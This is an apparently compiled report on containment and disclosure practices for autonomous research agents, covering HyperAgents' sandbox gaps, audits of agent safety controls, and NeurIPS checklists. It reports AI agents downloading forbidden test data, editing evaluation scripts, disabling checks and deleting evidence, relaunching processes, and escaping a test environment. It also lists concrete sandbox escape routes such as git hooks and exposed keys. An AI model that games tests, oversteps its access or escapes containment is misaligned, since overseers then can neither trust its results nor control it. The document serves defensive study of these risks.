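The agents could not change the scoring program, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite that rule. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.532 for the fixed rule and 0.428 for random choice. The differences were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to let agents control the rule.

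Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their containers had a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and enforced limits on time, memory and compute. The April 2026 HyperAgents documentation for the released code describes a more open container.

| Documented risk | What the code applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes or corrupts files | A new container for each generation, and a reset of the code afterwards | The agent can write to the user's own copy of the repository |
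| The agent uses too much computing power | 6 hours for rewriting and 5 hours for evaluation | Memory and processor limits are up to the user |
| The agent makes harmful network requests | No restriction, because the container shares the host computer's network | The internet and the local network |
| The agent drifts from its goal over many generations | Advice to read every change and to start with at most five generations | The user has to notice a problem and stop the run in time |

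The paper is a revision from November, so the team may have tightened the code since April. The team may also have run its own experiments in a stricter setup than the one it published. Anyone who installs HyperAgents should check the current code rather than rely on the paper's description.

The documentation acknowledges some of these gaps, calling the sandbox "not a complete security boundary" and advising users to set memory and CPU limits themselves. But the function that starts the container has no parameter for either limit, according to HyperAgents' *docker utils* reference page. Users would have to change the code or configure Docker separately, and many probably won't.

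### What a container isolates

A container gives a program its own file system and hides the computer's other processes from it. If an agent deletes everything in its home directory, it normally deletes only the container's copy. The container still shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine reduces this risk by running its own kernel. With either, much of the protection depends on what the user connects to the sandbox.

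HyperAgents runs its container on the host's network so that the agent can reach its language model. herdctl's *Docker Configuration*, the documentation of a small tool for running agents, rates this setting as high risk because it bypasses network isolation. A script in such a container can contact any website, as well as services meant only for programs on the same computer, such as a database without a password. According to its description in the HyperAgents paper, the agent's command tool has no internet access, but this is true only if something outside the agent blocks the connection.

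Mounted files are host files that a container can reach directly. Docker warns that an agent with write access to a mounted project can alter its build files and its git hooks, scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. If an agent plants a hook, its code may run outside the container the next time the user commits a change. HyperAgents resets the project with two git commands after each generation, but these do not restore altered hooks or remove files that git is set to ignore. Docker also warns that an agent can change files outside the project if the project contains hard links to them, which are second names for the same files.

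The user's credentials are exposed in the same way. HyperAgents has users keep their model keys in a `.env` file in the main project folder, which the container mounts. The documentation tells users to have git ignore this file, which prevents them from publishing the keys by accident but does not hide the keys from the agent. With the network open, a faulty or manipulated script could send the keys anywhere. Giving the container access to Docker itself would be worse. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent with such access has root-level privileges on the host and could escape the sandbox.

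Limiting the number of rounds does not limit spending. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that the number of model calls their agents make can vary within each round, limited only by the timeout. HyperAgents caps each model response at 16,384 tokens (word fragments), but the agent has been told it may modify the codebase that contains this cap. A budget is reliable only if the model provider, or a program outside the container, enforces it.

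Even if an agent never escapes its container, it can slow down or crash other people's work on a shared server when the container has no memory cap. For its robotics tasks, HyperAgents gives the container all of the machine's graphics processors, which is fine on a dedicated computer but could disrupt other users on a shared one.

### A minimal configuration

A small research group could close most of these gaps with the following set-up:

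- Machine: the container runs on a dedicated computer or virtual machine without private data. The agent has an ordinary user account and no access to Docker.
- Files: the container gets a copy of the code and a read-only copy of the data. The agent can write only to temporary space inside the container, which has a size limit.
- Network: the container can reach only a relay, a small program outside it that forwards requests to the model provider and to a local store of software packages.
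- Credentials and spending: the relay holds the model key, so the agent never sees it. The group creates the key for this project alone, and the relay refuses further requests once the budget is used up.
- Computing: Docker caps memory, processor use and the number of processes, and the container gets only the graphics processors assigned to it. A cap on processes would have contained The AI Scientist's relaunching scripts.
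- Time: a program outside the container ends each step, and the whole run, at a fixed limit.
- Scoring and records: the agent hands over its answers, and a separate container marks them. The solutions and logs stay where the agent cannot read or change them.

The relay is the most important safeguard here because it controls the network, the key and the budget at a single point. However, the agent can still put confidential data into a request to the model provider, and a package from the local store may contain malicious code. It is therefore safer to keep confidential data out of the container unless the task requires it.

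### DiscoveryAgent's forbidden download

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) shows why the network limit should be in place before the first run. The paper describes a system, developed mainly at Stanford University, that investigates a question over many rounds. A scientist can choose each round's hypothesis or let the system choose. The system saves its code, data and reasoning at every step, and separate audit agents can search these records.

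In one autonomous run, the system had to predict how mutations change protein function. The researchers had held back part of the data for the final test and told the system to avoid it. An audit agent later noticed that the system was using stored predictions and traced them to a download of the held-out data. A good test score would therefore have shown little about how well the model handled new proteins.

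The researchers restored the state saved at the end of round 5 and resumed from round 6, this time blocking specific web addresses and isolating system files more strictly. Further audits found no access to the test data in the later rounds. Because the system had saved its state along the way, the researchers could keep the earlier rounds and discard only the contaminated work. This is also an argument for publishing such records with an agent.

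The instruction had failed, so it was right to replace it with a block. But blocking specific addresses is weaker than allowing only approved ones, because a public dataset often has copies elsewhere. Kosmos, another research agent in the same comparison as DiscoveryAgent, had the same problem. It had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet, and the researchers excluded its result.

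It is harder to judge how often an audit would catch this kind of breach. In a separate test, the researchers falsified 25 of 50 claims about another project and asked an audit agent to find them. With the full records, the agent had an F1 score of 0.965, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With only the written report, it scored 0.268. Full records helped the agent find false claims, but the test did not cover forbidden actions, so it gives no detection rate for secret downloads.

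### Stopping a run

Closing the main program may not stop a self-modifying agent. HyperAgents normally stops and removes its container after each generation, even after an error. But the GitHub user Ryuketsukami points out in *improve*, a proposed code change, that the container remains if somebody kills the main program before the clean-up step. A script inside it may then keep running.

The operator can first use the relay described above to cut off the agent's access to the model, so that the agent cannot choose another action. Next, the operator stops the main program, so that it cannot start another container, and then stops the running containers. The operator should copy the logs before anyone deletes a container, and cancel the key if the agent might have seen it. A group can rehearse and time these steps on a harmless run.

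### OpenAI's rules and what a university group could adopt

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that agents at OpenAI left a test environment in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who helped investigate, told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motivations will get better at finding holes.

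Her argument matters to users of open agents because they can often change the model with a single setting. The READMEs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents contain the same sentence, which describes overtly malicious code as highly unlikely with the settings and models their developers used. That assessment does not cover a newer model that a user switches to.

OpenAI described stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after a research model had also gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

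An academic group could adopt most of the first rule by downloading data and packages beforehand, as long as the agent does not need live information. If the agent has to search the literature, the group can run the search in a separate container without private data, then disconnect the network before experiments start. Unlike OpenAI, most groups would still need one connection to a hosted model.

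Continual testing by a powerful model is less realistic. It costs money, and a testing agent that breaks out of a university server could do damage. A group could instead start every run with a script that repeats the pre-release check of the network limit, tries to read a key and write to a protected folder, and cancels the run if any attempt works. The group could occasionally ask a strong agent to look for other security holes, on a disposable machine and with permission from the university's security staff.

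A group with one or two servers could probably meet the 35-second limit, since it has far fewer jobs to stop than OpenAI. It would also have to stop any scripts that are already running, because they continue after the model's output is cut off. It is also harder to notice that a run needs stopping, because a HyperAgents rewriting step can last six hours and a Darwin Gödel Machine run two weeks, much of it at night or over a weekend. The relay could therefore trigger the halt automatically when the agent tries to reach a forbidden address or spends more than its daily budget, and a person could then decide whether the run may continue.

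## The AI Agent Index and code audits: which controls are missing

HyperAgents leaves its container's network open, and Biomni runs without isolation unless the user adds it. Audits of larger groups of agents give some idea of how common such gaps are. Their results suggest that most popular open-source agents have some approval step and a sandbox. Very few have tests for prompt injection, and most developers publish neither safety results nor full records of their agents' runs. None of the audits measured how well the controls work.

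*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) recorded what developers disclose about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a smaller group of widely used products. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) searched open-source projects for controls. Ding and colleagues recorded what the makers of research agents had released for others to check.

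| Audit | Sample | What the coders read | Check on the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, first edition | 67 agents available in 2024 | Public information, 33 fields per agent | Several authors reviewed the entries, and 36% of developers replied |
| AI Agent Index, 2025 edition | 30 prominent agents | Public information, 45 fields per agent | A second annotator reviewed every entry, and 23% of companies replied |
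| Code audit | 157 projects on GitHub with at least 100 stars | Code, settings, documentation and tests | Reviewers discussed unclear cases, but did not measure agreement |
| Research-agent survey | 24 runnable research systems | Full papers, and released code where available | A second coder labelled ten systems from their abstracts |

### What developers disclose about safety

The first edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 agents that could pursue a goal over many steps with little human help and were available as products or as open source. Casper and colleagues drafted an entry for each agent and asked the developer to correct it. Of the 67 agents, 13 (19%) had a formal safety policy. Only 5 (7%) had public information on internal safety tests, and 6 (9%) had it on external tests.

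Academic groups released code for 16 of their 18 agents (89%), but companies did so for only 17 of their 49 (35%). Casper and colleagues do not report safety figures separately for open-code agents, but their totals set a lower limit on how many lacked public safety tests or policies. Even if all six externally tested agents had open code, the other 27 of the 33 open-code agents (82%) would have had no public external test. By the same reasoning, at least 20 of the 33 had no public safety policy.

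The true numbers are probably higher, because most of the tested agents came from a few large companies. The *Further Details* page for the first edition of the AI Agent Index has the raw data and all 67 entries, so anyone could work out the exact figures.

The count also includes very general safety policies. The entry for Magentic-One lists Microsoft's company-wide policies on evaluation, reporting and security. Under controls, it lists only what the developers recommend to users, such as containers, log monitoring and human oversight. The share of agents with a policy about their own risks, controls and tests is therefore probably below 19%. Entries can also contain mistakes, and this one dates Magentic-One's announcement to November 2023, a year too early.

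The 2025 edition gives more detail on each agent:

- **Safety documents:** Four agents had a system card, a developer's report on risks and tests, that covered the agent itself. They were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- **Test results:** The annotators found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on third-party tests for 23.
- **Containment:** Nine agents had documented sandboxing or a virtual machine, and nine had no documented guardrails.
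- **Stopping:** Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they act autonomously.

Two of the four agents without a documented stop, Alibaba's Mobile-Agent and n8n, have open harnesses. People who run their own copy can usually end the program through the operating system, so they depend less on a stop button. But ending the program this way may leave other processes running, as it can with HyperAgents.

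In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, lead author Leon Staufer criticises developers who document the safety of the language model but say little about the agent built on it. Documenting the model's safety is not enough because a model may resist attacks on its own but not inside an agent, as the tests of Biomni and four other science agents showed.

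A more useful disclosure names the tester and the kind of test, so readers can see what the evidence covers. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that the outside organisation SecureBio tested the agent for biological risks. It also lists the benchmarks OpenAI used to test autonomy, and notes that OpenAI did not disclose the datasets for its cybersecurity tests, which outsiders therefore could not repeat.

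### Why the two editions show no trend

In the first edition of the AI Agent Index, 19% of agents had a formal safety policy. In the second, 15 of the 30 agents (50%) referred to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the increase could come from differences in which agents were chosen for each edition, rather than from progress on safety.

Staufer and colleagues included only general-purpose agents usable without software engineering skills. Each agent also needed substantial public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or one that belonged to certain AI industry groups. These conditions favour large companies, which are more likely to have a published framework. Of the 30 agents, 23 are fully closed products and seven have an open framework or harness.

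Twelve of the agents advertise research or information synthesis, but the edition excludes specialised scientific agents. Staufer and colleagues considered The AI Scientist and Magentic-UI, but neither is among the 30 agents listed on the AI Agent Index website.

Staufer and colleagues also kept only nine of the first edition's fields unchanged, deleted eight and added 16. Only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues attribute the lower response rate partly to the loss of academic groups, which had often replied to the first edition.

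The two editions therefore cannot show whether open research agents became safer or more transparent between 2024 and 2025. To find out, someone could answer the first edition's questions for the current versions of the research agents it covered.

### "None found" and "none"

When Casper and colleagues found no information, they wrote "None" or "Unknown", so readers of the first edition cannot always tell whether a developer skipped a test or just did not publish it. Staufer and colleagues separated the two cases by writing "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed the absence.

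The figures of 25 and 23 count agents for which information is missing, so some of their developers may have run tests privately. Staufer and colleagues report documented third-party tests for only three agents, but the entries for two others, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, also list outside tests. They may have used a stricter standard for the total.

For open-source agents, the annotators read the documentation and README files but not the code, so they could miss a container that the README does not mention or credit an agent with a protection that the code does not provide. For example, the documentation and code of HyperAgents differ on memory limits.

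The importance of public documentation depends on the control. A sandbox protects users even if it is undocumented, so an auditor needs to check the code. An unpublished safety test may have improved the agent, but users of an open agent choose the model, tools and machine themselves, and they need the published results as evidence for those choices.

### What the code of 157 projects contains

Dai and colleagues avoided some of these problems by examining the projects themselves. They searched GitHub for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and added projects from published lists. A project qualified if it used a language model, could be run or installed, and let the model act through tools, files, commands or a browser. The sample dates from May 2026.

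Reviewers had to support every label with visible evidence in the project, such as a setting, a test or a piece of code. They calculated how often each control appeared among the projects that needed it. For example, 148 of the 157 projects let the model run commands, and 103 of these (70%) had some form of sandboxing.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Approval or authorisation | Sandboxing | Permission rules | Protection of secrets |
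|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the computer | 148 | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| Files | 153 | Not reported | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| Passwords and keys | 155 | 92% | 69% | 66% | 64% |
| Plugins and external tools | 144 | 94% | Not reported | 68% | 65% |
| Browser sessions | 119 | 92% | Not reported | 72% | 67% |

Permission rules are policy checks on which tools, files or commands the agent may use. Protecting secrets includes redaction, the removal of passwords and keys from logs or tool outputs. Of the projects with browser access, 73% could also restrict which sites the agent visits or what data it uses there.

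Dai and colleagues count both prompts that ask a person to confirm an action and login requirements for a program's interface as approval controls. A login keeps out unauthorized users, but it does not make the agent wait for approval before it deletes a file. The share of projects that require approval for actions is therefore probably lower than 93%, though the study does not report by how much.

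A control may also cover only one of several routes to the same action. Dai and colleagues found overlapping routes in 152 projects. For example, an agent might ask permission before running a command when a person types the request in the terminal, but not when the same request comes through a plugin.

Some projects had more obvious gaps. In hexstrike-ai, a request could reach the computer's command line through an interface with no login, and the reviewers found no sandbox. In agenticSeek, model-written Python code could reach secrets the program stored, and no matching control protected them. Dai and colleagues present these as situations that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

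### Tests that fail when a control is removed

Most of the projects had ordinary software tests, but few had tests for attacks that are specific to agents:

- 137 projects (87%) had conventional tests, such as whether a tool reads its input correctly.
- 95 (61%) had security or safety tests, such as whether the agent can leave its sandbox.
- 78 (50%) had evaluations, benchmarks or attack-like scenarios that examine the model's choices.
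- 8 (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

The reviewers identified 45 projects in which a web page, file or other untrusted text could influence a later action. Of these, 44 had no adversarial test. The count of 45 seems low, given that 119 projects had browser access, so the reviewers may have missed others.

The open-source browsing agent browser-use has security tests, but the reviewers found no adversarial test of whether a page can redirect the agent. The existing tests check that it blocks forbidden sites, rejects a common trick with web addresses and removes passwords from its copy of a page. These protections could limit the damage from prompt injection, but a malicious page might still make the agent misuse a permitted site.

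The reviewers did not check whether controls worked in practice, even when they found both a control and a test for it. SafeScientist's tool-use monitor would count as present, although it let many unsafe tool calls through.

Dai and colleagues recommend a test for each powerful action that fails when someone removes the control. For a network restriction, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run a harmless script that tries to contact a forbidden address, and confirm that the connection fails.
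2. Remove the restriction on a disposable machine and run the same test again.
3. Check that the test now reports a problem. If it still passes, it was not testing the restriction.
4. Repeat the test through every route the agent can use, such as the terminal, the browser and plugins.

They also recommend defining each control by what it protects. For example, a rule that the agent may never read a particular key should apply however the agent tries to read it. This is more reliable than adding a separate rule to each tool, because a developer who later adds a tool may forget to give it the rule.

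This evidence shows that a control is switched on and covers the known attack routes, which a setting in the code alone does not show. The control may still fail against an attack its makers did not foresee.

The figures are also only a rough guide to research agents. Only 21 of the 157 projects were research or information agents, and Dai and colleagues do not report controls for this group separately. Nearly half of the projects were coding assistants or software engineering agents. The 100-star minimum excluded small prototypes, which may have fewer controls because fewer people maintain them and report problems.

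### Which research agents can others check?

Ding and colleagues studied a smaller but more relevant group. They found 125 candidates, 35 of which met the definition of an autonomous research agent. They coded 26 in detail: 24 runnable systems and two studies or position papers.

Code is now much easier to obtain than evidence of what happened during a run. Of the 24 runnable systems, 20 (83%) released code, but only nine (38%) released random seeds or execution traces. Sixteen (67%) explained how they had chosen the results they reported, and nine described a way to check whether an idea was new.

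The 38% figure overstates safety-relevant disclosure because it counts seeds as well as traces. A seed helps researchers repeat an experiment's random choices, but does not show which files the agent opened or which commands it ran. Of the systems whose coding appears in the main text, five released traces and one, ResearchAgent, released only seeds. Therefore, between five and eight of the 24 systems (21% to 33%) released traces.

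Human involvement in a system does not always mean human approval. Ding and colleagues' survey also found at least one point of human involvement in 21 systems (88%), but this could be as little as choosing the topic. Of the ten systems shown in the main text, only ChemCrow and CAMEO, a materials-research system that predates language-model agents, involved a person at each step.

Independent checks on results were rarer still. Nine systems used the results of one experiment to choose the next, but only CAMEO based that choice on an outside measurement. Seven relied on signals such as an internal score or an automated reviewer, and the last has no released evidence of how its feedback worked.

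### How reliable the survey's coding is

One person coded the full papers. For a random sample of ten, a second person then coded four features without seeing the first person's answers:

| Feature | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Released materials | 90% |
| Level of autonomy | 50% |
| Method of checking novelty | 60% |
| Disclosure of how results were selected | 60% |

Overall agreement between the two coders was 65%. The second coder read only the abstracts, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing information. The high agreement on released materials is also hard to interpret because, according to Ding and colleagues, abstracts rarely mention code, prompts or traces. A second reading of the full papers would be a much better test.

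The difference between 83% and 38% is large enough that a few coding errors would not reverse it. The finding about novelty checks and the levels of autonomy are less certain. Ding and colleagues did not run the released code, so the 83% includes any repositories that no longer work.

### Execution traces as a release requirement

Ding and colleagues turn their findings into a reporting checklist for reviewers. For each item, the checklist gives the failure that disclosure would help detect and the minimum evidence authors should provide. For example, a statement that the code is available would not help a reviewer who needs to know how many runs the authors discarded.

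A conference, university or funder could build on this approach by requiring execution traces with every research agent. A useful trace would contain:

- **The set-up:** the version of the code and model, the prompts, the tools and the permission settings.
- **The actions:** every tool call with its inputs, result and time, including calls that a control blocked.
- **Human decisions:** what the agent asked, what the person saw and how they answered.
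- **All attempts:** the number of runs behind each main result, with traces of the failed ones as well as the best.

The last item matters because a trace of one successful run can hide many failed ones. Readers know how selectively the three AI Scientist-v2 papers were chosen only because the developers disclosed it.

Full records helped DiscoveryAgent's audit agents find false claims and a forbidden download. But the harness must save these records where the agent being audited cannot edit them, or that agent could remove the evidence, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

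Publishing every trace in full could expose passwords, private data or instructions for making something dangerous, and long runs can produce more text than a reviewer has time to read. The agent's makers could instead remove sensitive passages and mark the cuts, publish an index of the main actions, and give the complete trace to a trusted reviewer. For an agent that works with dangerous chemicals, they might publish only harmless runs.

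Traces usually reveal a problem after it has happened, so they do not replace the other controls. But they take little extra work for a team that already keeps logs, and without them an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model, the harness or the user caused an accident.

### The controls most often missing

The table ranks controls by how often the audits did not find them. The percentages come from different samples and are too imprecise to settle the order of neighbouring items. The last three items are based on single cases because none of these audits counted them, so these gaps may be more common than their position suggests. The ranking omits approval gates because the code audit combined them with logins.

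A project that has neither a sandbox nor tests for prompt injection should start with the sandbox, even though the tests are missing more often, because a sandbox limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Blocking network access by default should also come early, since it takes little work and does not depend on recognising a harmful instruction.

| Rank | Missing control | Evidence | Basis |
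|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | Not found in 149 of 157 open-source projects (95%) | Count, from code and other project files |
| 2 | Published safety tests | No public internal tests for 62 of 67 agents (93%), and no external ones for 61 (91%) | Count, from disclosures |
| 3 | A formal safety policy | Not disclosed for 54 of 67 agents (81%) | Count, from disclosures |
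| 4 | Execution traces | Not released for 16 to 19 of 24 research systems (67% to 79%) | Count, from papers and released materials |
| 5 | Security or safety tests of any kind | Not found in 62 of 157 projects (39%) | Count, from code and other project files |
| 6 | Protection of passwords and keys | Not found in 56 of the 155 projects that needed it (36%) | Count, from code and other project files |
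| 7 | Permission rules for commands | Not found in 50 of the 148 projects that run commands (34%) | Count, from code and other project files |
| 8 | A sandbox for commands | Not found in 45 of the same 148 projects (30%) | Count, from code and other project files |
| 9 | Network access closed by default | HyperAgents shares the host's network, and the first AI Scientist left restrictions to users | Single cases |
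| 10 | Scoring that the agent cannot alter | The Darwin Gödel Machine disabled a check, and agents in The Agentic Scientist changed a test | Single cases |
| 11 | Limits on memory, storage and spending that the agent cannot change | The first AI Scientist used nearly a terabyte of storage, and HyperAgents sets no memory limit | Single cases |

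## NeurIPS impact statements and checklists: what conferences can enforce

Most agent releases lack published safety tests and execution traces, and a conference could require both before accepting a paper. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the largest AI conferences, has asked authors about the harms of their work since 2020. Its organisers can reject a paper or revoke its publication, but they cannot recall code that authors have already released. The checklist question about safeguards is written for models and datasets, so the makers of an agent can easily answer that it does not apply.

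### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS made a broader impact statement mandatory. It later replaced the statement with a few questions in a longer checklist. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly et al., 2025) criticises this change, arguing that the checklist does not reach a paper's readers and makes ethics look like bureaucracy. The published file does include the checklist, but it comes after the references and appendices, where few people are likely to look.

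The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) no longer requires a section on broader impacts, but says authors should still consider the negative effects of their work and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. Authors must complete a checklist of 16 questions on matters such as reproducibility, statistics, licences and research with human participants. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Question 10 asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and question 11 asks about safeguards. The checklist instructions say that NeurIPS will reject papers without a checklist before review.

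### Who reads the answers, and what can follow

Reviewers receive the checklist with the paper. The handbook suggests that they use it as a tool but does not tell them to verify each answer. It also says that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors deserve credit for being open about possible harms. This is sensible because authors who expected a penalty for "no" would have a reason to write "yes" or "not applicable". But as a result, authors who admit to having no safeguards will usually face no consequences.

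A reviewer or the area chair, who manages a paper's reviews, can flag the paper for ethics review if they see a serious problem. "Safety and security" is one of the categories on the form. The table shows who can act under the 2026 rules.

| Situation | Who acts | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The checklist is missing | The organisers | Rejection without review |
| The authors answer "no" to a question | The reviewers | Usually none |
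| Someone flags an ethical concern | The ethics reviewers | Comments that the authors can answer, but no power to reject |
| The concern is extreme | The programme chairs, who run the selection of papers | Rejection, however good the science |
| The authors violated the code of ethics | NeurIPS, even after publication | Loss of publication status, a report to their institutions, or sanctions at later conferences |

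The programme chairs have used their power. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2021 ethics review at NeurIPS led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection.

The NeurIPS code of ethics sets a low standard for agent developers. It says developers should take concrete steps to "recommend or implement" protections if their application could open security vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents. A README that advises users to run the agent in a container is a recommendation, so the first AI Scientist and Biomni would probably have met this standard, although neither isolates the agent's code by default.

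The NeurIPS organisers warn reviewers in the handbook that nobody has vetted the submitted code, and recommend running it in a Docker container, a virtual machine or a cloud computer without network access. They do not require authors to build the same protection into what they release. Nobody has to check whether authors did, because authors may submit a paper without code and reviewers do not have to read supplementary material. NeurIPS also accepts papers that are already public as preprints, so the review may come after the release.

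### How the safeguards question treats agents

Question 11 is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". Its examples of such data and models are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The safeguards suggested in the guidance are usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters. According to the guidance, many papers need no safeguards, and "not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks.

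A harness is neither data nor a model, and it can do damage without being misused. Authors who read the question literally can answer "not applicable" in good faith, and the checklist then contains no information about containers, network access or approval gates.

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. They wrote that the data and code for this test, called Agent4Sci, present no risk of misuse. They added that "Agents were subject to model provider safeguards", which they left outside the scope of their work. Tests of Biomni and four other agents showed that relying on the provider's safeguards is risky.

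The answer also leaves out protections the project has. In a pilot study, agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by changing the evaluation script or writing the expected outputs directly into the code. Zhong and colleagues then put the research and the evaluation in separate containers and kept the test data away from the research agent. A second agent scores the work, and a third, which looks for cheating, found none in the main experiments. The public repository includes the workflow for building the containers, so other users get part of this protection. A question about agents would have given Zhong and colleagues a reason to mention these protections.

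*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) describes a way to generate practice tasks and use them to train small models as research agents. Its checklist answer is "not applicable" because the manuscript does not currently release "high-risk generative model artifacts". According to another answer, the code had not been released yet either. The paper discusses misuse in an appendix. "Not applicable" is a reasonable answer for a paper without a release, but it would be out of date as soon as the trained agents were published. NeurIPS requires the checklist again in the final version of an accepted paper, which would be a good time to ask what is about to be released.

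Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same answer in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, a study of web-browsing agents. They released records of the agents' runs and did not expect a significant risk of misuse. Their answer may well be right, and three papers are too few to show how common such answers are. But someone reading only the checklists could not tell a low-risk release from one the question doesn't cover.

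The ethics statement in *AIM* is more informative. AIM is a system that chooses research ideas and passes them to coding agents. Besides isolated containers, the statement lists fixed verifiers (scoring programs that stay the same throughout) and a Solution Auditor as safeguards against risks such as exploitation of the scoring program. The auditor compares each idea with the code, the score and the record of the run. It discards a result if the solution is trivial, does not fit the task or earned its score by exploiting the verifier. If the code is valid but implements a different idea, the auditor rewrites the description of the idea to match.

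A reviewer could check each of these protections, whereas an answer of "not applicable" leaves nothing to check. According to the statement, the safeguards cannot remove every risk, and people must review the results before any consequential use. But to be useful to someone who installs such a system, a statement would also have to list the protections that come with the code and are on by default.

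### Recognised risks and countermeasures in security research

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025, revised 2026), Happe and Cito studied papers on offensive security agents to measure how often authors go beyond naming a risk. These agents look for weaknesses in computer systems and try to exploit them. Security professionals use them to test systems with the owner's consent, but a criminal could use them against anyone.

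Happe and Cito sampled 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present a working agent. They found 35 through a database search and the other 19 among later work citing two early papers in the field. They coded each paper on 11 points, including whether it recognised the risk of misuse, protected the experiment, reported an ethics review or gave advice to defenders. They took these points from the Menlo Report, an established set of research-ethics principles, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences, and added one about future models. One author coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two language models then coded the papers too, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

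| What the paper reported | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| At least one protection for the experiment, such as a sandbox or human confirmation | 49 (91%) |
| The risk of misuse | 31 (57%) |
| Any advice for defenders, including general advice | 17 (31%) |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision to proceed | 4 (7%) |

Concrete countermeasures include restricting access to the code, disclosing a newly found weakness to those who can fix it, and advising defenders specifically about AI attackers. Happe and Cito describe the gap between recognition and mitigation as roughly four to one. More directly, only seven (23%) of the 31 papers that recognised the risk had a concrete countermeasure, and about half had no countermeasure at all, not even general advice.

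Papers that published their code or prompts were not much more likely to include a concrete countermeasure. Of the nineteen that did so and also recognised the risk, only four had one. Nine papers in the full sample reported getting around a model's safeguards, but none mentioned telling the model's provider.

The result depends partly on what counts as a countermeasure. Happe and Cito did not count withheld code as a safety measure, because most papers that withheld it gave no reason. Their most generous calculation counts all withheld code and all general advice, which raises the number of papers with a countermeasure from 8 to 38. Researchers may also have taken steps that they did not report in their papers, so *Recognition Without Mitigation* treats missing information as a gap in reporting, not as proof of misconduct.

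The percentages should not be applied to research agents in general. An offensive tool is dangerous when it works as intended, so including a sandbox in the release helps less than it would with a data-analysis agent, where accidents are the more likely harm. But the papers on offensive agents and AIM's statement share a weakness. They explain how the researchers protected their own laboratories but give much less attention to what happens after release.

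Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit cannot show whether the rules work. All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics, but only two, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require an ethics section in every paper. USENIX also asks authors to describe their mitigations or list the risks that remain. Happe and Cito expect that authors can satisfy most of the rules by writing more, without preventing more harm.

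### What authors change after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues tested whether ethics review changes the research itself. They used submissions to ICLR, whose workshop reviewed papers by The AI Scientist, because ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had an ethics flag, and 1,857 of those were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers searched for later public versions of these papers, checked each match manually, and identified 446 resubmissions.

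They compared each ethical concern with the corresponding parts of both versions. In 217 cases (49%), they saw no relevant change. In another 153 (34%), the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a limitation or softening a claim. Only 76 cases (17%) involved changes to methods or procedures, such as removing personal identifiers, adding a safety evaluation, obtaining consent or restricting access to data.

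The researchers also read 25 complete review histories and interviewed three authors. During review, authors often promised changes that did not appear in the later version. This is understandable, since a promise can still lead reviewers to raise their scores, but reviewers have no influence after a rejection. In most of these cases, only one of the paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss it.

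The figure of 17% is not a clean measure of how well ethics review works:

- The sample leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication.
- It also leaves out authors who gave up a project because of the flag.
- Some concerns may have been mistaken, or may have needed only a clearer explanation.
- Authors may have changed a method for reasons unrelated to the flag, which would make the review look more effective than it was.

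Even so, the study gives little reason to think that a flag on a rejected paper will lead its authors to add a sandbox. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concern remains. Ordinary reviewers would not see the earlier review, which should limit the damage from a mistaken flag. The researchers also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change their data and experiments.

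### Stanford's condition on research funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier still. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement describing the risks their project poses to society and committing to ways of reducing them. A faculty panel from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for improvements. The researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

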